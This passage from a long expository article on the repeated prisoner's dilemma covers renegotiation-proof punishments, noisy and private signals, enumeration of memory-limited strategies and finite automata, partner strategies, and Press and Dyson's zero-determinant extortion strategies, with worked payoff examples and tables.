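During the penance, the offender can accept 0 now and 3 in the next round, or defect for 1 now and 0 in the next round. Accepting is better if 3δ ≥ 1, that is, if δ ≥ 1/3. The punisher has no reason to deviate, because defecting on a cooperator earns 5. The scheme is therefore subgame-perfect when δ ≥ 2/3. It requires more patience than grim trigger because the punishment is milder. Two rounds of penance would lower the threshold to about 0.58, but three would raise it to 0.69, because the offender would be more inclined to refuse the penance.

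At δ = 0.9, the punisher averages 3.2 from the start of the penance and the offender 2.7. Going straight back to cooperation would give them 3 each, so only the offender would want to renegotiate. No other arrangement would be better for both, because (3.2, 2.7) lies on the upper edge of the feasible region.

van Damme (1986), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, proved that sufficiently patient players can support any feasible outcome above the minmax payoffs with punishments that profit the punisher. The chance to renegotiate therefore rules out no outcome of the repeated prisoner's dilemma when players are patient. In a 1989 reply, Farrell and Maskin pointed out that this is not true of most games. In a repeated market where two firms choose how much to produce, for example, it reduces the range of collusive outcomes that the firms can sustain.

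Theorists disagree about what counts as renegotiation-proof. Under Farrell and Maskin's weaker definition, an equilibrium qualifies if none of the continuations it prescribes is better for both players than another one it prescribes. Permanent mutual defection qualifies because it prescribes only one continuation. A stricter definition also compares an equilibrium with other qualifying equilibria. Mutual defection then fails for patient players, because the penance scheme gives both of them more. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on “Renegotiation in repeated games”*, found a mistaken step in Farrell and Maskin's proof of sufficient conditions for the weaker definition, and gave a correct proof under slightly stronger conditions. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* still describes a satisfactory treatment of renegotiation as a long-standing challenge. The dispute over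 definitions doesn't affect the penance scheme, which satisfies both because all its continuations are efficient.

### Mistakes

Players sometimes defect when they meant to cooperate, or the reverse. Suppose each move has a small, independent chance of such an error, and both players see the move actually made. Punishments then happen even if nobody intends to cheat, so it matters how much they lower the players' payoffs as well as how well they deter cheating.

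If both players use tit for tat, each copies the other's previous move. The copied moves form two separate chains that pass back and forth between the players, and an error flips one chain from cooperation to defection or back. After enough errors, each chain is equally likely to be in either state. The four outcomes of a round are then equally likely, and each player averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25. This long-run average is the same however rare the errors are, because rarer errors flip the chains less often but also take longer to flip them back. With grim trigger, the first error leads to permanent mutual defection, and the long-run average is close to 1. Under the penance scheme, a single error leads to one round of penance.

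The damage is smaller in games that usually end before many errors accumulate. The right-hand column of the table gives the average payoff when δ = 0.9 and 1% of moves go wrong.

| Strategy used by both | Long-run average, very rare errors | Average at δ = 0.9, 1% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 1 | 2.69 |
| Tit for tat | 2.25 | 2.90 |
| One round of penance | 3 | 2.98 |

### Signals that both players see

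In many relationships the players do not observe each other's moves. In 1984, Edward Green and Robert Porter studied firms that see the market price but not one another's output. The price may fall because a firm has cheated by producing more, or because demand is weak. In their equilibrium, the firms restrict output until the price falls below an agreed level, compete for a fixed number of rounds, and then restrict output again. No firm cheats, so weak demand causes every price war, and the firms know this. They have to compete anyway, because a firm that expected no response to a low price would produce more.

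The standard payoffs show what such punishments cost. Suppose that after each round both players see a signal, which is bad with probability 0.1 if both cooperated and 0.5 if one defected. The payoffs in the table are now expected payoffs, so a player cannot deduce the other's move from a single result. After a bad signal, a shared random draw sends the players into permanent defection with probability φ. Let V be the average payoff while they are cooperating. A defection gains 2 points now and raises the chance of collapse by 0.4φ, so it does not pay if

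2(1 − δ) ≤ 0.4φδ(V − 1).

The players want φ to be as small as this condition allows. Even when both cooperate, collapse follows with probability 0.1φ, a quarter of the increase that deters defection. The expected cost to each player is therefore a quarter of the 2-point temptation, and V = 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. If a is the chance of a bad signal after cooperation and b the chance after one defection, the general formula is

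V = R − (T − R)·a/(b − a).

This formula does not contain δ because two effects cancel out. More patient players need a smaller φ, but they lose more if cooperation collapses. At δ = 0.9 the players need φ = 0.37, and below δ ≈ 0.77 even φ = 1 does not deter defection. Unless a defection more than doubles the chance of a bad signal, this kind of cooperation is impossible at any δ.

The loss arises because the signal does not show who defected, so the punishment has to hurt both players. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin proved in 1994 that patient players can avoid this loss if the signals distinguish one player's deviations from the other's. The players can then transfer payoff from the player who more likely defected to the other, much as in the penance scheme, and a folk theorem holds. In a game with two players and two moves each, their condition requires at least three possible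 signals.

Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, analyse a prisoner's dilemma with only two signals. The good signal has probability 0.9 if both players cooperate, 0.8 if one defects and 0.1 if both defect. However patient the players are, the best equal payoff they can reach without randomising their moves is 1 each, less than full cooperation would give. Randomising raises it to about 1.04. The bad signal becomes very likely when both players defect, so a player who occasionally defects makes the signal more informative about the other's move. The gain is small because the extra defections also lower payoffs.

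### Signals that only one player sees

If each player receives a separate signal about the other's move, grim trigger can fail even when the signals are very accurate. Jehiel and Samuelson explain why in *The Analogical Foundations of Cooperation* (2023). Suppose both players intend to use grim trigger, and one receives a bad signal after the first round. That player knows the other's strategy was to cooperate, so the signal must be an error. Defecting in response would probably start a punishment, so the player ignores the signal. But if players ignore bad signals after the first round, either can safely defect in that round. Hitoshi Matsushima turned this reasoning into a theorem. If the signals are independent and players neither randomise nor act differently after histories that give them the same beliefs, every equilibrium repeats an equilibrium of the stage game, which in the prisoner's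 dilemma means permanent defection.

Later work relaxes one or other of these conditions. George Mailath and Stephen Morris allowed the signals to be so closely correlated that a player who sees a bad signal can be fairly sure the other has seen one too. Tadashi Sekiguchi let the players randomise at the start between grim trigger and always defecting, so a bad signal is evidence that the other player chose to defect. For example, suppose signals are wrong 5% of the time and there is a 10% chance that the other player chose to always defect. After one bad signal, that chance rises to 0.095/0.14, or about 68%, which gives the player good reason to stop cooperating.

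Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki, and separately Michele Piccione, avoided such inferences. In their equilibria, each player randomises in a way that leaves the other indifferent between cooperating and defecting after every history, so neither needs to know what the other has seen. The early versions required almost perfect signals. Matsushima and Yuichi Yamamoto extended the approach to less accurate signals by having players judge each other on a long block of rounds, which averages out the noise. Their method works only if the signals are independent, because otherwise a player could guess partway through a block whether they would pass, and stop trying. Takuo Sugaya's folk theorem, published in 2022, removed this restriction and covers almost all games in which each player has enough possible signals.

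All of these folk theorems hold signal quality fixed and describe what sufficiently patient players can do. Sugaya and Alexander Wolitzky have since let patience and signal quality vary together, and found that cooperation depends on how much the players learn relative to how heavily they discount. Firms that adjust their output every day instead of every month have a δ closer to 1, but they learn less from a day's sales than from a month's. Adjusting output more often may therefore not help them cooperate.

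Jehiel and Samuelson suggest that players may also cooperate because they have a simplified view of their opponent. In their model, players learn from a record of past games, which lists the moves but not the private signals. They sort the histories into those with no defection so far and those with at least one, and assume that their opponent cooperates at the average rate for each group. In a small example, these rates are 5/8 and 1/4. A player therefore expects a defection to make the other much less likely to cooperate, even though the other cannot see it directly. This belief is mistaken, but it deters defection much as grim trigger's threat does, and can sustain cooperation when signals are private.

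### When players are unsure of the discount factor

Another weakness of the equilibria with randomisation is that they depend on the exact value of δ. Defecting always earns more in the current round, so a player will randomise only if the later rewards for cooperating, discounted by δ, exactly make up the difference. Cavounidis and colleagues therefore study Blackwell equilibria, in which the same strategies must be an equilibrium at every δ above some threshold. Such strategies suit players who expect a long relationship but don't know how long, as well as firms or political parties whose members differ in patience.

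When players in the prisoner's dilemma see each other's moves, requiring punishments to be believable barely restricts them. Grim trigger, the penance scheme and the repeating patterns behind the folk theorem all work whenever δ is high enough.

However, players can no longer randomise. A player who randomises at every δ in some range must get the same total from both moves throughout that range. As in the proof about tit for tat, the payoffs must then match in every round, including the current one. In the prisoner's dilemma, the current round's payoffs never match, because defecting immediately earns at least 1 point more. With public signals and no shared random draw, players therefore lose the small gain that randomising gave them in the two-signal example. With independent private signals, cooperation depends on players being indifferent between their moves, so the only Blackwell equilibrium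 outcome is permanent defection.

This negative result holds only if the signals are exactly independent. In an earlier version of the paper, Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that this is a special case, although the literature often uses it. They also show there that when moves are visible, the ordinary folk theorem holds again if each player knows their own discount factor and the players tell each other their discount factors every round.

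Grim trigger can also sustain cooperation when players have some doubt about each other's patience. *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (Maor, 2010) studies players who know their own δ but not the other's, and who either follow grim trigger or always defect. A player should cooperate only if the other is likely enough to cooperate. With the standard payoffs, the required probability is 1/2 for a player with δ = 0.6. At δ = 0.9 it is only 1/17, because a player who cooperates rather than defects loses 1 point against a defector but gains 16 against a grim trigger player.

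## Enumerating simple strategies and computing equilibria

The previous sections started with an outcome and looked for threats to support it. Theorists also work in the other direction, listing every strategy of some simple kind and testing each one. There are infinitely many strategies in total, but only finitely many if players remember just the last few rounds.

### How many strategies there are

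A round has four possible outcomes, so a player who remembers n rounds distinguishes 4^n recent histories. A deterministic rule, which never randomises, picks one of two moves after each history, so there are 2^(4^n) such rules. With one round of memory there are 16, with two there are 65,536, and with three there are about 1.8 × 10^19. A computer testing a billion rules a second would finish the two-round list almost at once but need about 585 years for the three-round list.

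These counts leave out the opening rounds, before players have a full memory. With one round of memory, a strategy must also specify a first move, which doubles the count from 16 to 32. With two rounds, it must specify a first move and a second move for each of the four possible outcomes of the first round, which raises the count from 65,536 to about 2.1 million. In simulations from 1987, Axelrod gave strategies three rounds of memory and stored each as 70 binary digits, six of them for the opening. García and van Veelen put the number of possible strategies at 2^70, or about 10^21. Axelrod used populations of 20 strategies and ran them for at most 150 generations, so each run could try at most 3,000 strategies.

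Some of the 32 strategies with one round of memory always behave alike. A player who opens with cooperation and cooperates after every round in which they cooperated will never defect, so their planned responses to their own defections are never used. Four strategies fit this description, and all of them always cooperate. The 16 strategies that open with cooperation therefore produce 13 kinds of behaviour. By the same argument, the 16 that open with defection also produce 13, for a total of 26.

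The programmer Stuart Ferguson ran all 26 strategies against one another in 200-round matches (*Prisoner's Dilemma Revisited*, 2024). Grim trigger won and tit for tat came ninth. Always defect came third, because the list includes many strategies that cooperate with a defector. When he repeatedly removed the lowest scorer, the last four left were grim trigger, tit for tat, win-stay lose-shift, and a strategy that defects only after being the sole cooperator. Using a complete list avoids the bias of Axelrod's tournaments, which depended on what people chose to submit. But it gives every strategy equal weight, including many that nobody would choose, so the scores are no better a guide to how a strategy will do against the opponents a player actually meets.

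### Finite automata

Another way to limit strategies is to represent each one as a finite automaton, or Moore machine, with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies a move and how the other player's move determines the next state. In *Evolutionary stability in the infinitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, Linster studied players who use two-state machines. If both states specify the same move, the machine always cooperates or always defects. Otherwise its last move identifies its state, so its next move depends only on what the two players did in the last round. Two-state machines therefore produce the same 26 strategies as one round of memory.

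With three states the two limits are no longer equivalent. The penance scheme from the previous section needs only three states, if the machine reads both players' moves: both players cooperate, player 1 owes a penance, or player 2 owes one. But no fixed number of remembered rounds is enough to follow it. Suppose the players have taken turns defecting on each other for a long time, and player 2 was the last to defect. If player 1 started the sequence, player 2's last defection was a punishment, and both should now cooperate. If player 2 started it, that defection was a new offence, and player 2 now owes a penance. To tell these cases apart, the players have to remember who started the sequence, however long ago that was.

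A finite automaton can run any deterministic rule with finite memory by using a state for each recent history, though this may take many states. García and van Veelen mention a 1993 study that allowed machines with up to eight states. Some of these machines used strategies that depended on events more than three rounds back, but eight states were too few to represent every strategy in Axelrod's three-round set.

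### Testing the sixteen rules against themselves

The one-shot deviation test shows which of the 16 rules are subgame-perfect when both players use them. The table applies this test with the standard payoffs. C stands for cooperation and D for defection. A pair of letters gives the player's own last move first, so CD means the player cooperated and the other defected. The first column lists each rule's next moves after CC, CD, DC and DD, in that order.

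| Next move after CC, CD, DC, DD | Name | Subgame-perfect when | A profitable departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| C C C C | Always cooperate | Never | Defect after CC |
| C C C D | | Never | Defect after CC |
| C C D C | | Never | Defect after CC |
| C C D D | Repeat own last move | Never | Defect after CC |
| C D C C | | Never | Defect after DC |
| C D C D | Tit for tat | Never | Defect after CC if δ < 2/3; cooperate after DD if δ > 1/4 |
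| C D D C | Win-stay, lose-shift | Never | Defect after CC |
| C D D D | Grim trigger | δ ≥ 1/2 | None if δ ≥ 1/2 |
| D C C C | Opposite of grim trigger | Never | Defect after DD |
| D C C D | Opposite of win-stay, lose-shift | Never | Defect after CD |
| D C D C | Opposite of tit for tat | Never | Defect after CD |
| D C D D | | Never | Defect after CD |
| D D C C | Alternate own moves | Never | Defect after DD |
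| D D C D | | δ = 1/4 only | Defect after DC if δ < 1/4; cooperate after DD if δ > 1/4 |
| D D D C | | Never | Defect after DD |
| D D D D | Always defect | Every δ | None |

The first four rules fail because a player who has just been exploited cooperates again, so a defector loses nothing. To support steady cooperation, a rule has to prescribe cooperation after CC and defection after CD. The next four rules do this, and are the same four that survived Ferguson's eliminations. Of these, only grim trigger passes the test, so grim trigger and always defect are the only two of the 16 rules that are subgame-perfect over a range of δ.

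Win-stay, lose-shift just misses. If one player defects from mutual cooperation, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. The defector earns T and then P, instead of R twice, so nobody gains by defecting if

R + δR ≥ T + δP, that is, if δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P).

With the standard payoffs this threshold is 2/2 = 1, so the rule fails at every δ below 1. If T were 4 instead of 5, the rule would be subgame-perfect for δ ≥ 1/2. Grim trigger would then need only δ ≥ 1/3, because its punishment never ends.

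Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, reached the same short list by a different route. They considered players who use reinforcement learning, a method in which a learner estimates from experience how much each move is worth in each situation. One player learns the best reply to the other's fixed rule, then the other learns the best reply to the result, and so on. The learning settles when each player's rule is the best reply to the other's. Among pairs of identical deterministic rules with one round of memory, only always defect, grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift can be such resting points over a range of δ. Grim trigger needs δ above (T − R)/(T − P), and win-stay, lose-shift needs δ above (T − R)/(R − P). These are the thresholds from the deviation test, except that a learner must strictly prefer the prescribed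 move. (Their formula for the rule that passes only at δ = 1/4 has T − S in the denominator, but their own equations give T − P.)

The results agree because the learner estimates the value of each move after all four outcomes, including those that would not occur if both players followed the rule, and subgame perfection also requires the rule to be optimal after all four. However, not every starting point leads to one of these rules. The calculation also assumes that the learner tries every move in every situation often enough to learn its value, which may require the other player to make occasional errors.

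*Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Ueda, 2021) proved that these equilibria remain equilibria when the players can remember more rounds. Against an opponent who responds only to the last round, any two histories with the same last-round outcome leave a player facing the same future, so remembering more cannot help. For the same reason, a rule that passes the test in the table is a best reply to itself among all strategies, not just among the 16. Ueda also found three rules with two rounds of memory that form learning equilibria, but did not work through all 65,536 such rules algebraically, as Usui and Ueda had done for the 16. A computer could test them all at any particular δ.

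### Partner strategies

A player can also cooperate with some probability between 0 and 1 after each outcome. There are infinitely many such rules, even with one round of memory, so theorists look for inequalities that identify the useful ones. Akin (2012), in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found such inequalities for players who do not discount the future. He called a rule "good" if it always cooperates after mutual cooperation and no opponent can average R or more against it without both players averaging exactly R. Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund (2015), in *Partners or rivals?*, extended his work to games with discounting. They called these rules "partner strategies" and also required them to cooperate in the first round.

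The derivation is easiest without discounting. Let player 1 cooperate with probability x after CD, y after DC and z after DD, and always after CC. Over a long game, player 1 must switch from cooperation to defection as often as from defection to cooperation, give or take one switch. Player 1 stops cooperating only after CD, with probability 1 − x, and starts again only after DC or DD. If v(CD), v(DC) and v(DD) are the long-run shares of rounds with these outcomes, then

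(1 − x)·v(CD) = y·v(DC) + z·v(DD).

This holds whatever player 2 does, and it limits how often player 2 can exploit player 1. Compared with steady cooperation, player 2 gains T − R in each CD round, loses R − S in each DC round and loses R − P in each DD round. The equation gives the number of profitable rounds that player 2 gets for each unprofitable one. Each DC round allows y/(1 − x) CD rounds, and each DD round allows z/(1 − x). Player 2 therefore loses by departing from mutual cooperation if

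(T − R)y < (R − S)(1 − x) and (T − R)z < (R − P)(1 − x).

With the standard payoffs, these conditions are y < 1.5(1 − x) and z < 1 − x.

For example, suppose a player uses tit for tat but forgives a defection with probability q. Then x = z = q and y = 1. The first condition requires q < 1/3 and the second q < 1/2, so the strategy is a partner when q < 1/3. An opponent who always defects earns 1 + 4q on average, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation when q < 1/2. Alternating between defection and cooperation is more profitable. The alternating player earns 5 in one round and, with probability q, 3 in the next, for an average of (5 + 3q)/2. This is 2.95 at q = 0.3 and 3.1 at q = 0.4.

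Some forgiveness helps when players make mistakes, because any q above zero eventually ends the retaliation that a mistake sets off. If mistakes are very rare, the players average close to 3 per round, compared with 2.25 under tit for tat.

With discounting, player 2's gain from defecting first also counts. Hilbe and colleagues' conditions are the two inequalities above with (T − R)(1 − δ)/δ added to each left-hand side. For tit for tat with forgiveness they reduce to

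q < 1 − 2/(3δ).

A player can forgive about 26% of defections at δ = 0.9, only 11% at δ = 0.75, and none at δ = 2/3. Grim trigger has x = y = z = 0, which makes both conditions as easy as possible to satisfy, so if any strategy with one round of memory is a partner at a given δ, grim trigger is too. With the standard payoffs, grim trigger is a partner only when δ is above 1/2.

Hilbe and colleagues also showed that two opponents are enough to test whether a strategy with one round of memory is a partner, provided that the strategy cooperates first and after every round of mutual cooperation. One opponent always defects, and the other defects only in the first round and after each round of mutual cooperation. If both opponents earn less than R, so does every opponent who doesn't settle for mutual cooperation, however long that opponent's memory.

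Akin distinguished good rules from those of "Nash type", against which no opponent can average more than R but some opponent may average exactly R while the player using the rule averages less. Win-stay, lose-shift is an example with the standard payoffs. Against a permanent defector, it alternates between cooperation and defection. The defector earns 5 and 1 in turn and so averages 3, the same as it would from mutual cooperation, while the player using win-stay, lose-shift averages only 0.5.

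Two players using a partner strategy are in a Nash equilibrium, but the equilibrium need not be subgame-perfect, because the partner conditions concern only what the other player can earn. With the standard payoffs, tit for tat is a partner strategy when δ is above 2/3, but it is never subgame-perfect.

Some players may care more about not falling behind. Hilbe and colleagues call a strategy competitive if its user never earns less than the opponent. With discounting, a competitive strategy has to defect in the first round, because otherwise a permanent defector would earn more than its user. A partner strategy has to cooperate in the first round, so no strategy is both. Without discounting, the first round doesn't affect the long-run average payoff, and tit for tat and grim trigger are both partner and competitive strategies, but neither reliably restores cooperation after a mistake.

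### Searches with longer memories

With longer memory, a rule can combine these properties even when players make mistakes. Yi, Baek and Choi (2017) searched the deterministic rules with two rounds of memory for ones that meet three criteria. Two players using the rule should cooperate almost all the time if mistakes are rare. No opponent should be able to earn more than a player using the rule in the long run. A player using the rule should earn more than an opponent who always cooperates, which prevents unconditional cooperators from gradually replacing the rule in a population.

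One rule that meets all three is a modified tit for tat. After defecting by mistake, the player does the opposite of the other's last move. The player returns to tit for tat once both have cooperated, or once the other has defected alone twice in a row. Suppose both players use this rule and player 1 defects by mistake. In the next round, player 1 defects again because player 2 cooperated, and player 2 defects in retaliation. In the third round, player 1 cooperates because player 2 defected, and player 2 copies player 1's last defection. Both then cooperate. The mistake leads to the outcomes DC, DD and CD, so each player earns 6 over three rounds instead of 9.

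In 2020, Murase and Baek used a supercomputer to search the rules with three rounds of memory for what they call friendly rivals. These strategies maintain cooperation with each other and never let an opponent come out ahead in a game without discounting. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* reports that only a tiny fraction of the rules qualify, though even one in a million of the 1.8 × 10^19 rules would be about 18 trillion. Murase and Baek concentrate on a strategy they call CAPRI because they can describe it in a few plain instructions. The player cooperates after mutual cooperation, accepts punishment for a mistaken defection, punishes the other's defection once, takes up an offer to end mutual defection, and defects in all other circumstances. After a single mistake, CAPRI players return to cooperation following one round of punishment, as in the penance scheme.

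Glynatsi, Akin, Nowak and Hilbe (2024) studied probabilistic strategies that respond to the other player's last n moves. Because there are infinitely many of these, they give conditions for being a partner instead of counting the strategies that qualify. They also found a finite test for each strategy. If player 1 responds only to player 2's last n moves, player 2 needs to consider only those moves when choosing a reply, so some deterministic rule based on them is a best reply. There are 2^(2^n) such rules (16 for n = 2 and 256 for n = 3), and a computer can check every one.

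These searches use different criteria, so their results are not directly comparable. The searches by Yi and colleagues and by Murase and Baek require a strategy to avoid falling behind any opponent, while the partner conditions do not. A forgiving version of tit for tat can be an excellent partner and still earn less than an opponent who exploits its forgiveness.

### When complexity is costly

Longer memory and additional states may also be a burden. In 1986 Ariel Rubinstein proposed a game in which each player chooses a finite automaton to play the repeated game and prefers simpler automata. Dilip Abreu and Rubinstein developed the analysis in 1988. In the simplest version, each player seeks the highest long-run average payoff and breaks ties by choosing the automaton with fewer states. Even this slight preference for simplicity rules out many equilibria.

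If both players use grim trigger, neither ever uses the state that specifies defection. A player can remove that state, always cooperate, and earn the same payoff with a simpler machine. But then the other player can defect without punishment. The same problem affects tit for tat. In an equilibrium of the machine game, each machine must use all its states, so the players have to carry out any threat at least once.

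They can do this by defecting first. Suppose T is 4, the other payoffs are standard, and both players use win-stay, lose-shift but start by defecting. They cooperate from the second round on, so each machine uses both its states. If one player later defects, the other returns to the state that specifies defection. A permanent defector would alternate between payoffs of 4 and 1, averaging 2.5, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation, so neither player can earn as much with a simpler machine. If T is 5, the arrangement fails because a permanent defector also averages 3 and needs only one state.

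Abreu and Rubinstein proved more generally that in equilibrium, whenever player 1 repeats an earlier move, player 2 must also repeat the move it made at that time. To see why, suppose player 1 has two states that both specify cooperation, and player 2 cooperates when player 1 is in one of them and defects when player 1 is in the other. Player 1 can merge the two into a single state and let player 2's move determine which state comes next. The merged machine plays the same way with one state fewer, so the original pair was not an equilibrium.

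The players therefore make either matching moves in every round or opposite moves in every round. With the standard payoffs, their average payoffs must lie on the line from (1, 1) to (3, 3) or on the line from (4, 1) to (1, 4). The folk theorem's example of (4, 1.5), in which player 2 always cooperates and player 1 defects every other round, is no longer possible. Mutual defection is still possible, because each player needs only one state for it. Penalizing complexity thus narrows the range of equilibria considerably but does not select cooperation. Binmore and Samuelson come closer to selecting it in *Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata* by adding a form of evolutionary stability, under which only outcomes with the highest total payoff survive.

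A limit on the number of states can make cooperation possible even when the players know which round is last. Suppose they play 100 rounds and both use grim trigger. The only profitable deviation is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in round 100, and a machine needs 100 states to count that far. A machine with 99 states can delay its first defection only until round 99, which earns 5 and then 1, no more than cooperating twice. So if neither player can use more than 99 states, both playing grim trigger is a Nash equilibrium, and the backward induction argument no longer applies.

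### Computing equilibria without a list

Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti developed a method for finding what players can earn in equilibrium by working with payoffs, without examining strategies one by one. An equilibrium specifies moves for the current round and, for each possible outcome of that round, a continuation payoff for each player, which is the player's average payoff from the next round on. The continuation payoffs must make the prescribed moves worthwhile, and they must also be the payoffs of some equilibrium.

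This definition is circular, but it can be turned into a procedure that starts with a set of payoffs large enough to contain every equilibrium payoff. Each step keeps only the payoffs that some current moves can produce, combined with continuation payoffs from the set, without giving either player a reason to deviate. The next step does the same with the smaller set. Under standard conditions, the sets converge to the set of subgame-perfect payoffs.

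The standard game with δ = 0.4 illustrates the steps. The players share a random signal, and the computation starts with all feasible payoffs that give each player at least 1. For both players to cooperate in the current round, 0.6 × 3 plus 0.4 times each player's continuation payoff must be at least the 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 from defecting. Each player therefore needs a continuation payoff of at least 4. They can't both average 4, so the first step rules out mutual cooperation.

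When one player exploits the other, the two earn a total of 5 in that round. The initial set allows a joint continuation payoff of up to 6, so their joint average is at most 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 6 = 5.4. Replacing 6 with 5.4 in the next step gives 5.16, the step after gives 5.06, and the limit is 5. The exploited player needs a continuation payoff of at least 2.5, and half the maximum joint payoff is enough at every step. The procedure converges to the triangle of payoffs with corners (1, 1), (4, 1) and (1, 4), the same set direct calculation gave for this range of δ.

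The set of equilibrium payoffs may have an irregular shape, so a computer needs a way to represent it. The method in *An Approximate Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium Computation Technique for Repeated Games* covers the possible payoffs with a single box, then splits it into smaller and smaller ones. At each stage it discards any box that cannot contain an equilibrium payoff, given the boxes that remain. It can include equilibria in which players randomise privately, and it produces strategies in the form of finite automata. Ehud Kalai and William Stanford proved that such automata are enough for an approximation. For any subgame-perfect equilibrium and any small margin, some finite automaton gives every player nearly the same payoff as the equilibrium does, and no player can gain more than the margin by departing from it after any history.

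The task is much easier if the players care only about their long-run averages and one equilibrium is enough. In 2005, Michael Littman and Peter Stone published an efficient algorithm for two-player repeated games. It follows the proof of the folk theorem, choosing target payoffs and a repeating pattern of moves that reaches them. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, the target is (3, 3) and both players cooperate in every round. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm that finds an equilibrium for every two-player game played only once. Repetition helps because the threat of punishment can support so many outcomes that the algorithm can choose a convenient one.

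### Strategies outside the list

García and van Veelen point out that what counts as an equilibrium depends on the strategies available to the players. At δ = 0.6, alternating between defection and cooperation earns more against tit for tat than cooperating does. Tit for tat still appears stable if the only strategies considered are always cooperate, always defect and tit for tat, because that list omits the alternating strategy, which is one of the 26 with one round of memory.

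The penance scheme is simple, but it does not appear among the 16 rules, the 65,536, or the 1.8 × 10^19, because no fixed memory can implement it. The number of rules that pass a test therefore describes only the list, not how common good strategies are in general or how likely players are to find one.

Even a list of all computer programs would lack a best reply to some of the programs on it. Dargaj and Simonsen build strategies with no such reply by treating the other player's moves as answers to questions about programs. In certain rounds, the other player's move must indicate whether a particular program would finish with the output 0 or with some other output. Meanwhile, the strategy runs these programs one step at a time and punishes the player if one finishes and shows that an answer was wrong. If a program never finishes, either answer is safe.

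A player who answered every question correctly would escape punishment, so a best reply exists. But Dargaj and Simonsen use a result from the theory of computation that no algorithm can do this. Any opponent that follows an algorithm will therefore eventually make a mistake and earn less than the best possible payoff. Earlier work had established this for the prisoner's dilemma without discounting, and Dargaj and Simonsen extended it to every two-player game in which a player can earn more than the minmax payoff. No list of programs, however long, can therefore contain a best reply to every program.

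## Strategies that fix the relation between the two payoffs

A partner strategy limits what an opponent can earn. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player who remembers only the previous round can also force the two long-run average payoffs to satisfy a linear equation, whatever the other player does. The player does this by choosing the right probabilities of cooperating. Press and Dyson called such rules zero-determinant strategies. With an extortionate one, the user's gain over mutual defection is always a fixed multiple, greater than 1, of the opponent's gain.

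Press found the first examples by accident while searching for stable strategies with a computer program that kept crashing, as he explains in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (Press and Dyson, 2012), a discussion on the website Edge. The program relied on the assumption that a player's strategy always affects that player's own score. The points where this was false, and the program crashed, all lay on a plane. Press showed the problem to Dyson, who sent him the general equations a day later.

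### How one player can force the relation

Suppose player 1 cooperates with probability 11/13 after CC, 1/2 after CD and 7/26 after DC, and never cooperates after DD. Player 1's own move comes first in each pair. As in the derivation of partner strategies, player 1 must stop cooperating as often as they start again, give or take one switch. They stop with probability 2/13 after CC and 1/2 after CD, and start again with probability 7/26 after DC. With v again standing for the long-run share of rounds with each outcome, this means that

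(2/13)·v(CC) + (1/2)·v(CD) = (7/26)·v(DC).

Multiplying by 26 gives 4·v(CC) + 13·v(CD) = 7·v(DC). The numbers 4, 13 and 7 also appear in the payoffs if we measure each player's gain over the 1 point they each get from mutual defection.

| Outcome | Player 1's gain | Player 2's gain | Player 1's gain minus three times player 2's |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| CD | −1 | 4 | −13 |
| DC | 4 | −1 | 7 |
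| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The long-run average of the last column is −4·v(CC) − 13·v(CD) + 7·v(DC), which must be zero. Writing π₁ and π₂ for the players' average payoffs, we get

π₁ − 1 = 3(π₂ − 1).

The argument uses only player 1's rule, so the equation holds against any opponent, including one with a much longer memory.

To force a general relation απ₁ + βπ₂ + γ = 0, player 1 calculates α × own payoff + β × other's payoff + γ for each of the four outcomes. Player 1 then chooses probabilities so that the results equal p(CC) − 1, p(CD) − 1, p(DC) and p(DD), where p is the probability of cooperating after each outcome. Some relations are impossible because they would require a probability below 0 or above 1. The name "zero-determinant" comes from Press and Dyson's proof, which expresses απ₁ + βπ₂ + γ through a determinant, a number calculated from a square table. These probabilities make two columns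 of the table match, so the determinant is zero.

With the standard payoffs, the probabilities that force π₁ − 1 = χ(π₂ − 1) are

1 − 2φ(χ − 1), 1 − φ(4χ + 1), φ(χ + 4) and 0.

Here χ is the extortion factor, and φ can be any positive number up to 1/(4χ + 1). The choice of φ affects how readily player 1 changes moves, but not the relation between the payoffs. The example has χ = 3 and φ = 1/26. Setting χ = 1 and φ = 1/5 gives tit for tat, which forces equal long-run payoffs.

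### Why the opponent does best to cooperate

Under this equation, player 2 can only gain by making player 1 gain three times as much. On the graph of feasible payoffs, the equation is a line that starts at (1, 1) and leaves the region on the edge between (3, 3) and (5, 0). Player 2 reaches the point where the line leaves the region by always cooperating. The only outcomes are then CC and DC, in the ratio 7 to 4. Player 1 therefore averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 41/11, or 3.73, and player 2 averages 21/11, or 1.91, which is the most player 2 can earn with any strategy.

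Even a habitual defector has a reason to start cooperating. Suppose player 2 cooperates once after mutual defection and then goes back to defecting. Player 2 loses one point by doing this. With probability 7/26, player 1 responds by cooperating, and then continues for two rounds on average, each worth an extra 4 points to player 2. The expected gain is 56/26, or about 2.15 points, which is more than the point lost.

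Press and Dyson simulated an opponent that made small changes to its strategy that raised its own score. With an extortion factor of 5, every run ended with the highest payoffs the relation allows, 3.94 for the extortioner and 1.59 for the opponent. They had no proof that this always happens.

The extortioner in the example does much less well against opponents who do not adapt.

| Player 2's strategy | Player 1's average | Player 2's average |
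|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| Toss a coin every round | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.36 | 1.45 |
| Tit for tat | 1 | 1 |
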